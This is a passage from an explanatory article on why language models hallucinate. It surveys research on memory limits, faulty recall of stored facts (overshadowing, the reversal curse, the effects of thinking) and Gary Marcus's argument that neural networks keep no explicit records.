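The argument starts with a universe of plausible claims, such as every possible pairing of a person with a birthday. A small, randomly chosen set of these, the key set, is true, and under the closed-world assumption all the others count as false. A model is trained on every true claim, then must give any claim a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence that the claim is in the key set. Because the training data has no missing facts and no errors, any mistakes must come from limited memory.

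The Bloom filter, which dates from 1970, is a standard programming tool for this task. It saves space by storing an array of bits instead of copies of the items. All the bits start at 0. To add an item, the program uses several formulas, called hash functions, to turn the item into positions in the array, and sets the bits there to 1. To test an item, it checks the bits at that item's positions. If any bit is 0, the item was never added. If all of them are 1, the item is probably on the list, but other items may have set those bits. The filter therefore never rejects a listed item, but it accepts some unlisted ones, and it accepts more of them when the array is smaller.

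Guo and Li prove a minimum memory cost for any such system. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores it gives to facts, and μ_N the distribution it gives to false claims. When facts are a tiny share of the universe, the memory needed per fact is at least the smallest value, among all distributions that keep errors within chosen limits, of

KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) · log₂[μ_K(x) / μ_N(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible scores x. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. If facts and false claims get the same scores, it is zero, since a system that can't tell them apart needs no memory. The cost rises as false claims become less likely to get scores typical of facts. The bound is also achievable, at least in the limit of very many facts.

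### The best use of scarce memory

The best pattern of scores depends on how errors are penalised. Guo and Li first use log loss, a form of the cross-entropy loss that pretraining minimises. For a score of x, the penalty is −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. The only best pattern under this penalty gives every fact the same score, x*. Most false claims get 0, but a share of them, q*, also gets x*.

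All the facts have the score x*, and a false claim has that score with probability q*, so the sum has only one term and the cost is log₂(1/q*) bits per fact. Each additional bit therefore halves the share of false claims that pass as facts. For birthdays, this works out as follows:

| Bits per fact | False claims scored like facts (q*) | Wrong dates per person, out of 364 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 91 |
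| 4 | 6.3% | 23 |
| 6.6 | 1% | 4 |
| 8.5 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

Forgetting facts is a poor alternative because the log loss on a true claim grows without limit as its score approaches 0. Giving doubtful claims a middling score doesn't help either. Most false claims can be ruled out from memory and safely given a score of 0, but the rest can't be distinguished from facts, so they must get the same score as facts. No cut-off can remove these errors afterwards, because one high enough to reject the remaining false claims would also reject every fact.

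The value of x* depends on the mix of claims in training. With 2 bits per fact and equal weight on facts and false claims, x* is 80%. But if training included all 365 dates for each person in equal numbers, one true date would share its score with 91 false ones, and x* would be about 1%. The theorem therefore explains why a model must give some false claims the same score as true ones, but a shortage of memory doesn't by itself produce high confidence.

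Guo and Li's second version covers systems that only accept or reject each claim, and here forgetting some facts does save memory. A system that accepts every fact and 1% of false claims needs 6.6 bits per fact. If it rejects half the facts and still accepts 1% of false claims, it needs 2.3 bits per fact. A cautious chatbot makes the same trade-off when it refuses questions it could have answered correctly.

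### The price of an exact list

Eliminating false acceptances would take unlimited memory in an infinitely large universe, and as much memory as an exact list in a finite one. Guo and Li's main experiment uses 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. There are 26¹⁵ possible strings, so writing one out takes 70.5 bits. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 12.4 bits per string and leaves a minimum of about 58.

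An explicit table needs at least this much memory, but it never accepts a string that isn't on the list. The whole list would take about 110 kilobytes, compared with 4 kilobytes at 2 bits per string. A computer's disk can easily hold 110 kilobytes, but a network storing 2 bits per parameter would need 29 parameters for every string.

Conventional programs can also use the lower-memory method. Guo and Li describe a filter based on hash functions whose memory use can be brought arbitrarily close to the theoretical minimum, and it accepts false claims at the rate the theorem predicts. A program that compresses its records this heavily makes the same kind of mistake as a neural network. Exact records avoid this mistake because they keep enough information to identify each entry.

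### How closely networks followed the prediction

Guo and Li trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to recognise the 15,145 strings. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Every training step included all the listed strings and an equal number of new random ones. Most unlisted strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as listed ones, as predicted. When training put little weight on the listed strings, both sets of scores spread out, which the theorem doesn't predict.

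The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the errors the networks made, so the pattern of scores was close to the one that needs the least memory. The divergence doesn't measure how much of their storage the networks used, which Guo and Li estimate separately at nearly 2 bits per parameter.

They then adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters, to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. They made the false ISBNs realistic by using genuine opening digits and valid check digits. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, and the model did no better on ISBNs than on random numbers. Some of the "false" ISBNs may belong to real books, since they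 only had to be missing from the list.

The adapters stored just 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. Guo and Li attribute this to the limits of small adapters, but Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, suggest another reason. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older and smaller model. Adapters on its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 0.53 bits per parameter, while adapters of similar size on the other main type of layer stored 2.27. Guo and Li's low figure probably understates what an adapter can hold, because they adapted only attention layers and presented each fact just 80 times.

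### From recognising claims to answering questions

A chatbot usually has to produce an answer, not score a list of candidates. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse that task. Suppose each question has K equally likely answers and the model has seen all of them in training. If it gets a share D of the questions wrong, it needs at least

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1)

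bits per fact, where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Perfect recall of birthdays takes 8.5 bits each. With 2 bits, a model that answers every question must get about 66% of them wrong, even though it has seen every date.

With the same memory, the model could instead store 23% of the birthdays perfectly and abstain on the rest. That would avoid all false answers, but only if the model had an index of which birthdays it had kept. The formula assumes this index takes no memory. If the model keeps one birthday in ten, the index takes about 4.7 bits for each one kept. A filter would take less memory, but it would sometimes accept people whose birthdays were not stored, and the model would then generate false dates for them. Guo and Li's limit therefore also applies to a model that abstains.

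Wang and colleagues also taught invented facts to Qwen3-8B through adapters of different sizes. For a given adapter size, the model made more errors on these facts as their number grew, and larger adapters could take more facts before errors increased. Facts missing from the training set can't explain these errors, because the questions were about facts it contained.

### Testing the assumptions

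Some facts follow from others. A person's birth date determines their age and star sign, so a model can use one stored fact to answer several questions. Wang and colleagues show that such structure reduces the number of separate facts a model must store. But rules take up memory too, and *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that they compete with arbitrary facts for limited space. In its experiments, adding facts that follow from rules didn't necessarily help a model recognise the arbitrary ones, though the conflict was smaller in larger models. The theorem therefore applies best to details like dates and identification numbers, which few rules can predict.

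The fixed memory budget is harder to defend. In the theorem, the budget is the information the parameters hold about the facts in question, which may be far less than they could hold. Guo and Li argue that the budget is small in practice because training discourages pure memorisation and networks learn general patterns first. They cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li, who trained networks on 400,000 invented profiles. On people who appeared only four times, a network with about 253 million parameters was right about 40% of the time, and it invented details when it failed. A network with 7.2 million parameters was wrong about almost all of these people.

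The two networks probably failed for different reasons. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller one had room for 36 bits per profile, while each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies takes about 50. If the profiles were similar to those biographies, the smaller network was too small. The larger one had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, so it can't have been full. It had not learned enough from four appearances. The theorem covers both cases because it applies regardless of why the parameters hold so little. But in the second case, the root cause is that the facts are rare, so the argument from limited memory is close to the argument from rare facts.

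The theorem also assumes that a model accepts claims by applying a cut-off to a single score. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because answering several times or checking its own work can't give a model new information about the facts if it draws only on its parameters. At most, the model can make better use of the information already there. A more serious limitation is that q* is a share of all false claims, and people don't ask chatbots about claims drawn at random. A q* of 25% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of a chatbot's answers will be false.

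### Why outside storage escapes the limit

The limit applies only to information stored in the model's parameters. If a program looks up a birthday in a table and gives the matching record to the model, the table stores the exact data, at 58 bits per entry in the example of the strings, and the model does not need to remember that birthday. Guo and Li give this as the reason document retrieval, which fetches outside text for a model to read before it answers, can reduce hallucination. The program still has to find the right record, and the model has to use it instead of relying on its parameters.

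## The argument that stored facts are recalled wrongly

A language model may correctly name the Boardwalk club when completing a sentence about Oasis's first gig, yet name the wrong band when asked who played their first gig there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to distinguish "empty shelves", facts that the model's parameters do not hold, from "lost keys", facts that the parameters hold but the question does not bring out.

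A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in some setting close to its training text, and recalls the fact if it can produce it when asked. The argument from faulty recall concerns facts that a model has encoded but fails to recall. It does not cover facts that a model fails to encode because they are rare or its memory is limited.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens' vectors into later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. The final vector at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token.

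Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They described three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at its last token, here "Music". This enriched vector comes to hold many attributes of the company at once.
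2. The words that express the relation, "is owned by", pass information to the vector at the end of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's vector.

The researchers converted the enriched vectors into the words each vector would make most probable, to find out what information it contained. The words from GPT-2's vector for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it, and switching off the early MLPs cut this share by about 88%. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

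Before the extraction step, the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's vector favoured, so extraction has to pick it out from many others. A binding error could easily arise at this step. In a knowledge base, the identifier p1 stands for one person whatever her attributes are, whereas GPT-J's vector for the pianist Ferruccio Busoni favoured words such as "music", "piano" and "composition", which fit many other pianists too. If extraction goes slightly wrong, the answer may be a fact about one of them. This is an inference from the mechanism, because Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, about 1,200 per model.

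Later studies differ on where the facts are stored. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account in which an MLP's weights connect a "Michael Jordan" feature to features for facts about him, so that activating the first automatically activates the others. Geva and colleagues had found some of these links in attention instead. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that a small transformer can also store all of a subject's attributes in superposition in the subject's vector and use the MLP only to select the one that matches the relation. In experiments with artificial facts, training produced this arrangement. The researchers then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that held new facts. The MLP still selected the right attributes, so it had learned a general method of selection rather than a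 list of facts. They ran only preliminary tests on large pretrained models, so it is unclear how much those models work this way.

### Frequent facts crowd out rare ones

A model is more likely to select the wrong fact when that fact shares most of the question's words and occurs more often in training than the right one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea because "North Korea" outweighs "singer". They also asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and it named Kaplan, who wrote a different, better-known paper on scaling laws.

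To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. The sentences came in competing pairs, analogous to "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". If the first phrase is much more common, a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Since the training data contained no errors, any wrong ending had to come from how the model learned.

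The researchers compared how often a model gave the common ending to the rare prompt with how often it gave that ending to the common prompt, where it belongs. The ratio of these rates, R, followed a logarithmic law:

R = α · log(P / P_c)

P is the number of common sentences for every rare one, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. R rose in the same way as the prompt grew longer relative to the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven tokens, "singer", distinguishes the prompt from the one about a politician.

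R also rose with model size, which seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models recall more facts. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), found the same rise in fine-tuned versions of existing models. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), which treats the popularity ratio as the fundamental cause, suggests that larger models extend a common pattern to rarer cases more quickly. A larger model could do this and still store more facts overall. But the experiments deliberately made facts compete and used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues could not check the law in leading models because their training data is not public.

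It is also unclear whether overshadowing is a failure of recall. The test prompts were training sentences without their endings. If a model cannot complete "Happy Groundhog" even in that setting, it has not encoded the phrase in the sense used here. The best evidence that something of the rare fact survives comes from a correction method that needs no further training. It runs the prompt twice, once with the neglected word hidden, and scores each possible next token y by

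log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the word hidden)

If the model neglects the word "African" in a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning, the method lowers the scores of names the model would have given without that word. On a test set built by the method's developers, it raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 21.6% to 49.5%. The model's parameters must have held some information about the facts the method recovered, though about half the answers were still wrong.

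### Facts that models recall in only one direction

A language model may recall a fact in the order it was trained on but not in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". When every sentence about a celebrity put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the name came first, it gave the right description for 50.0% of names but never the right name for a description. Asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", it assigned Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name.

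The same thing seems to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the names of those parents and asked for their famous children, it succeeded 33% of the time. This is probably because text about celebrities usually names the celebrity first. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training text.

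Models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure is not one of logic. It is also not inevitable, since a symbolic program can search a single record in either direction and some neural networks do better than GPT-3. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learned by filling in gaps in text, got about 80% of reversed questions right in a test where Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) improved results by training on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They report that the problem otherwise persists even with trillions of training tokens, because some facts appear far more often than others in ordinary text.

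### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Faulty recall explains why a model fails to find the right fact, but not why it then states a false one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a possible reason in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built a simplified copy of the model from features that represent recognisable concepts, traced which features activated or suppressed others, and tested the results by changing features in the original model.

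Without the usual chat format, the model completed the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", as a base model might, although Batkin isn't a known athlete. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said that it could find no record of him.

The chat format changed the model's response by activating a group of "can't answer" features. These features appear to be on by default in any chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For a well-known person such as Michael Jordan, features for a known entity or a known answer suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess.

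The mechanism can go wrong when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't available. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, these features were inactive and the model said it could not name a paper.

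The signal that determined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answered depended at least partly on how familiar the name was, whereas a database search returns an empty result when it finds no matching record. This does not show whether the model had encoded any of Karpathy's real papers. The same circuit could produce a false answer whether a fact was missing or stored but inaccessible, so it only partly supports the argument that stored facts are recalled wrongly.

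The evidence also comes from selected cases in one model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They got clear effects only when they changed the features by much more than their normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

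### Facts that models know but do not use

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the authors' test, *Scientist QA*, in which models chose between two scientists with similar careers. Each of the 2,925 questions gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then a fact that rules one out. The models could not search the web.

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. Suppose a model is asked which of them was a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The last clause rules out Einstein, so the answer is Fermi. A model may still choose Einstein, because text about special relativity often mentions him and seldom says who did not formulate it. Hu and colleagues use this example to illustrate the theory and do not report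 that a model gave this answer.

In their mathematical account, a prompt activates competing paths, each made up of a cue and a relation that the model retrieves from that cue. Here the shortcut runs from "special relativity" to Einstein, and the correct path uses the negation to reach Fermi. If π is how often each path occurs in the pretraining text, the odds are roughly at least

P(Einstein) / P(Fermi) ≳ [π(shortcut) / π(correct path)] × [P(Einstein | shortcut) / P(Fermi | correct path)]

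Suppose the shortcut is 100 times as common, and each path gives its own answer with 90% probability. Einstein is then 100 times as probable as Fermi. This calculation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the paths, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A weaker assumption is that the prompt shifts the balance only within limits. If the words "did not" made the correct path 20 times as probable relative to the shortcut, Einstein would still be 5 times as probable as Fermi, but if they made it 200 times as probable, Fermi would be twice as probable as Einstein.

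To see whether wrong answers came from ignorance, Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. In the main test, the models saw the description and the two names but no biographies:

| Model and setting | Wrong answers | Questions with both separate facts right | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
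| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |

Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of wrong answers came on questions where the model got both separate facts right. Choosing between the two names at random would be wrong half the time, so DeepSeek without reasoning did only moderately better than chance, even with both facts available.

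The models could compare two scientists well when Hu and colleagues put both profiles in the prompt. Six of the eight settings then made no errors, and the worst was wrong 3.4% of the time. The difficulty was therefore in using the deciding fact when the prompt did not supply it. But the test required the models to choose a name, so it does not show how often they would state the same errors in ordinary conversation or admit doubt. Gemini's lead also warrants caution because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

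In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, and also when at least one was in the top 1% for fame. These results don't support a simple preference for famous names, and models should do relatively well on pairs like Einstein and Fermi. Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and an institution or award. They could not measure how often these links appear in the training data, so the experiment shows that models fail to use facts they can state, but it doesn't show that the frequency of these links is the reason.

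### Testing encoding and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues made the broadest attempt to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in pretraining data. An automated process selected facts that should be hard to guess and checked that each question had only one answer. The researchers then removed a few faulty items by hand.

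Two tasks test whether a model has encoded a fact. In one, the model must complete the original passage, which is cut off just before the answer. In the other, a question replaces the passage's final sentence. These passages average 116 words. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two wordings ask for the fact in the same direction as the passage, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask for it in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Four multiple-choice versions test whether the model can recognise the answer.

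The models answered every question eight times. If c answers were correct and i were incorrect, the question's grade was

g = c / (c + i)

and a grade above 0.5 counted as a success. A model had encoded a fact if it succeeded on at least one of the two passage tasks. It knew the fact only if it succeeded on all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues tested recall with and without thinking, meaning that the model generates intermediate text before its answer. They tested encoding only without it, so that a model could not get credit for working a fact out. The results sort facts into five profiles:

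| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. Most of their failures on this benchmark were on facts they had encoded.

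Smaller models failed to encode more of the facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of them, while the 27-billion version failed on 23%. Recall failures were more common in the larger models because they had stored more facts that they could fail to recall. Limited memory and faulty recall can therefore both be correct explanations, for models of different sizes.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. If the researchers had measured only correct answers, much of this gap would have looked like missing knowledge.

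The direction of the question mattered less than in the experiment with invented celebrities. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the passage's order and 74% in reverse. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder for any model. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but cannot always produce it in reverse. The evidence does not fully support this, because a model that sees Oasis among the options can use the forward association from the band to the Boardwalk. It could recognise the right option without having stored any link from the club to the band.

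### How far the WikiProfile results reach

The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded after one success in two tasks, but as known only after four out of four. Wording made no significant difference, so the stricter standard matters mainly because it includes reverse questions. A looser standard would shrink the gap but not eliminate it, since GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had encoded even on questions in the original direction.

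A 116-word passage might also help a model guess an answer it never stored. For instance, a detailed account of a politician's career may leave only a few plausible constituencies. The selection process was meant to exclude such cases, and Gemma 3's smallest version failed on 85% of the facts despite having the same passages. But larger models can guess better, so this does little to rule out guessing as part of the 95% to 98% figure. Passages about events after a model's training ended would be a better check, because the model could complete them only by guessing.

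Results from thinking models offer some further evidence that the encoding test measures stored facts. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. This difference would be expected if thinking helps models find stored facts. Guessing could also produce some of it, because a fact that is easy to guess from its passage may also be easy to guess without it.

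The choice of facts limits the results more seriously. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, including its least-viewed pages, and page views measure readers' interest, not how often a fact appears in training text. WikiProfile does not test facts that people have scarcely written down, so the near-complete encoding of Wikipedia facts is weak evidence of how many of these rarer facts a model has encoded.

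The prompts also told models to give only a short answer. Abstentions and other ungradable answers were rare, so a failure on WikiProfile is usually a false answer. In a chat, the same models might decline to answer more often. The benchmark therefore shows where factual errors can come from, but it does not estimate how often users will see them.

### Correct answers that lose inside the network

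Researchers can also look for inaccessible facts in a network's intermediate vectors. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, did this with small open models of up to 14 billion parameters, using questions about facts such as people's birthplaces. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether its middle layers ranked the first token of the right answer above the first tokens of up to eight similar but wrong answers.

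The study used three methods of reading the vectors, because any one method might find a pattern that the model does not use. In the eight main models, the first method found the right token in 23% to 42% of failures. A trained probe found it in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. The vectors therefore do contain the right answer in some failures, but these small models give little support for the idea that they do in most. This fits the results from WikiProfile, in which small models more often failed to encode the fact at all.

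Ruscio and Thompson also compared the scores that the final layer gives to possible next tokens. They measured the margin

M = score of the right token − score of its strongest rival

which is negative when the model selects a wrong token. On average, the final layer already favoured the rival in about two-thirds to four-fifths of failures, partly because it favours frequent tokens. This resembles overshadowing, but removing the part of the signal linked to token frequency recovered only 2% to 5% of the right tokens. A rare answer needs support of its own as well as a weaker rival.

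When the researchers raised support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes, the model chose that token in 83% to 92% of failures. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears, because the researchers had to know the answer to choose which token to support, and the same change could make a model produce a fact it had never stored. Even with the added support, the complete answer was right in only 31% to 38% of the failures.

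Their comparison of prompt formats is more informative. For some questions, a model succeeded with one format and failed with another. Copying an intermediate vector from the successful run into the failed one restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while a vector from a different question did so in at most 12%. The model could evidently produce the fact, and the prompt format determined whether it did. These tests used only 18 to 45 prompt pairs per main model, so the exact rates are uncertain.

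### Why thinking helps and how it can mislead

If a small change of format can help a model recall a fact, text the model generates itself may help too. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with or without thinking. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and needed no chain of deduction. Thinking still improved the results, about as much on simple questions as on complex ones.

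Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This text contains no information, but accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Each additional token gives the network another pass to process the question. On the harder set, however, the benefit declined once the repeated text passed about 2,000 tokens.

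The content of the thinking helped as well. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched thinking off and supplied the list without the statement identifying the tenth king, and the model was right again. Meaningless text of similar length did not help. The researchers call this effect factual priming, because recalling related facts makes the right one easier to produce.

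Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured whether at least one of up to 100 answers was correct, and a model can improve on that measure by making more varied guesses. More varied guesses are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because accuracy on a single attempt also rose, and Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models more consistent in their correct answers. In WikiProfile, thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for popular ones, and reduced GPT-5's gap between directions from 9 points to 2.

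Models don't necessarily use thinking well when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that an instruction to think step by step improved recall in models that already think by default, although they don't need the instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also improved recall. In *Scientist QA*, high thinking cut Claude's errors by about three-quarters but slightly increased Gemini's.

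Thinking also gives a model more opportunities to state something false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the factual claims in the models' intermediate text against web searches. When every claim was correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the harder set of questions, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both the false claims and the wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. A false claim becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the answer, and it can keep the model from recalling a fact it has stored.

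## The argument that language models keep no explicit records

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, argues that language models are unreliable because they keep no explicit records of facts. A database can find the record of Oasis's first gig from either the band or the club, while a language model may be able to recall the gig from only one of them. If Marcus is right, more training text and more parameters would not be enough to eliminate hallucination, because the problem is how networks store facts.

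### A comedian and a chicken

In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, a newsletter post from May 2025, Marcus discusses a biography of the American actor Harry Shearer by Google's AI Overviews. It correctly said that Shearer voices characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it described him as British, though he comes from Los Angeles, and connected him with *Jaws*, which he had nothing to do with. It also gave the bass player's name as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. Almost all of the correct information was on Wikipedia, so a shortage of text can't explain the errors.

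Marcus's explanation has three steps:

1. To state facts about individuals reliably, a system needs something like a database, with a record for each individual.
2. A language model has no such database. It learns which words tend to occur together.
3. Similar individuals occur with similar words, so the model sometimes gives one of them an attribute that belongs to others.

Marcus compares the output to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the blanks in a ready-made text. Here the text might be "[person] is a [nationality] [profession] known for [work]". Many actors, comedians and musicians are British, so "British" often occurs near the words that describe Shearer and can end up in the blank for his nationality. Marcus writes that models don't have "a database of records like any proper business would", and that they also lack a model of the world to check their output against.

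This explains "British" fairly well, although Spinal Tap is a fictional English band, so the word may have come from Shearer's character rather than from British entertainers in general. It explains "David Stanhill" less well. Neither Marcus nor Shearer knows of anyone by that name, so it does not seem to be a detail taken from a real person. AI Overviews also draws on search results, and the error could have come from how it used them.

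Marcus's favourite example is ChatGPT's false claim that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. According to Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings*, Tim Spalding had asked ChatGPT to write Marcus's biography and mention his pet. Marcus guesses that the name came from another Gary, Gary Oswalt, who illustrated a book with "Henrietta" in its title. A simpler explanation for why the biography included a pet is that the prompt presupposed one. A program searching for a pet in Marcus's record would have found none. The example therefore illustrates the lack of an empty result better than it illustrates the blending of facts about different people.

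### Aunt Esther's lottery win

The argument long predates ChatGPT. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) trained a small network on facts about 16 people, then on one new fact, that Aunt Esther had won the lottery. The network learned the fact, but its output also indicated that 11 of the other 15 people had won.

This happened because the network used the same hidden units for everyone, the units between its input and its output. People with similar descriptions activated many of the same units, so changing the connections for Esther also changed the output for the others. This sharing also makes networks useful. After another network learned that an emu is a bird, it correctly gave the emu feathers and wings without further training. But when it learned that a penguin is a bird that can't fly, it also classified the penguin as a fish, with gills and scales as well as feathers.

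Marcus cites a trade-off that the psychologists John Hummel and Keith Holyoak described in 1993. If each of N units stands for one concept, the network can represent only N concepts, but it can activate several at once without confusing them. If every pattern of active units stands for a concept, the network can represent up to 2ᴺ concepts, but combining two patterns may produce the pattern for a third concept. With three units, if 100 stands for Esther, 010 for Elaine and 110 for Oda, activating Esther and Elaine together produces the pattern for Oda.

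*The Algebraic Mind* builds on a 1988 critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Marcus (1998) quotes their claim that anyone who can think one thought can also think others with related contents. For instance, someone who hears the new name Dweezil as the subject of one sentence can at once use it as the object of another. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange. A list of active features doesn't allow this, because "box", "pot" and "inside" are the same three features whether the box is in the pot or the pot is in the box. *The Algebraic Mind* extends the critique from the structure of thoughts to the identity of individuals. A simple network can't distinguish two cats with the same features, Felix and Morris, because both activate it in the same way.

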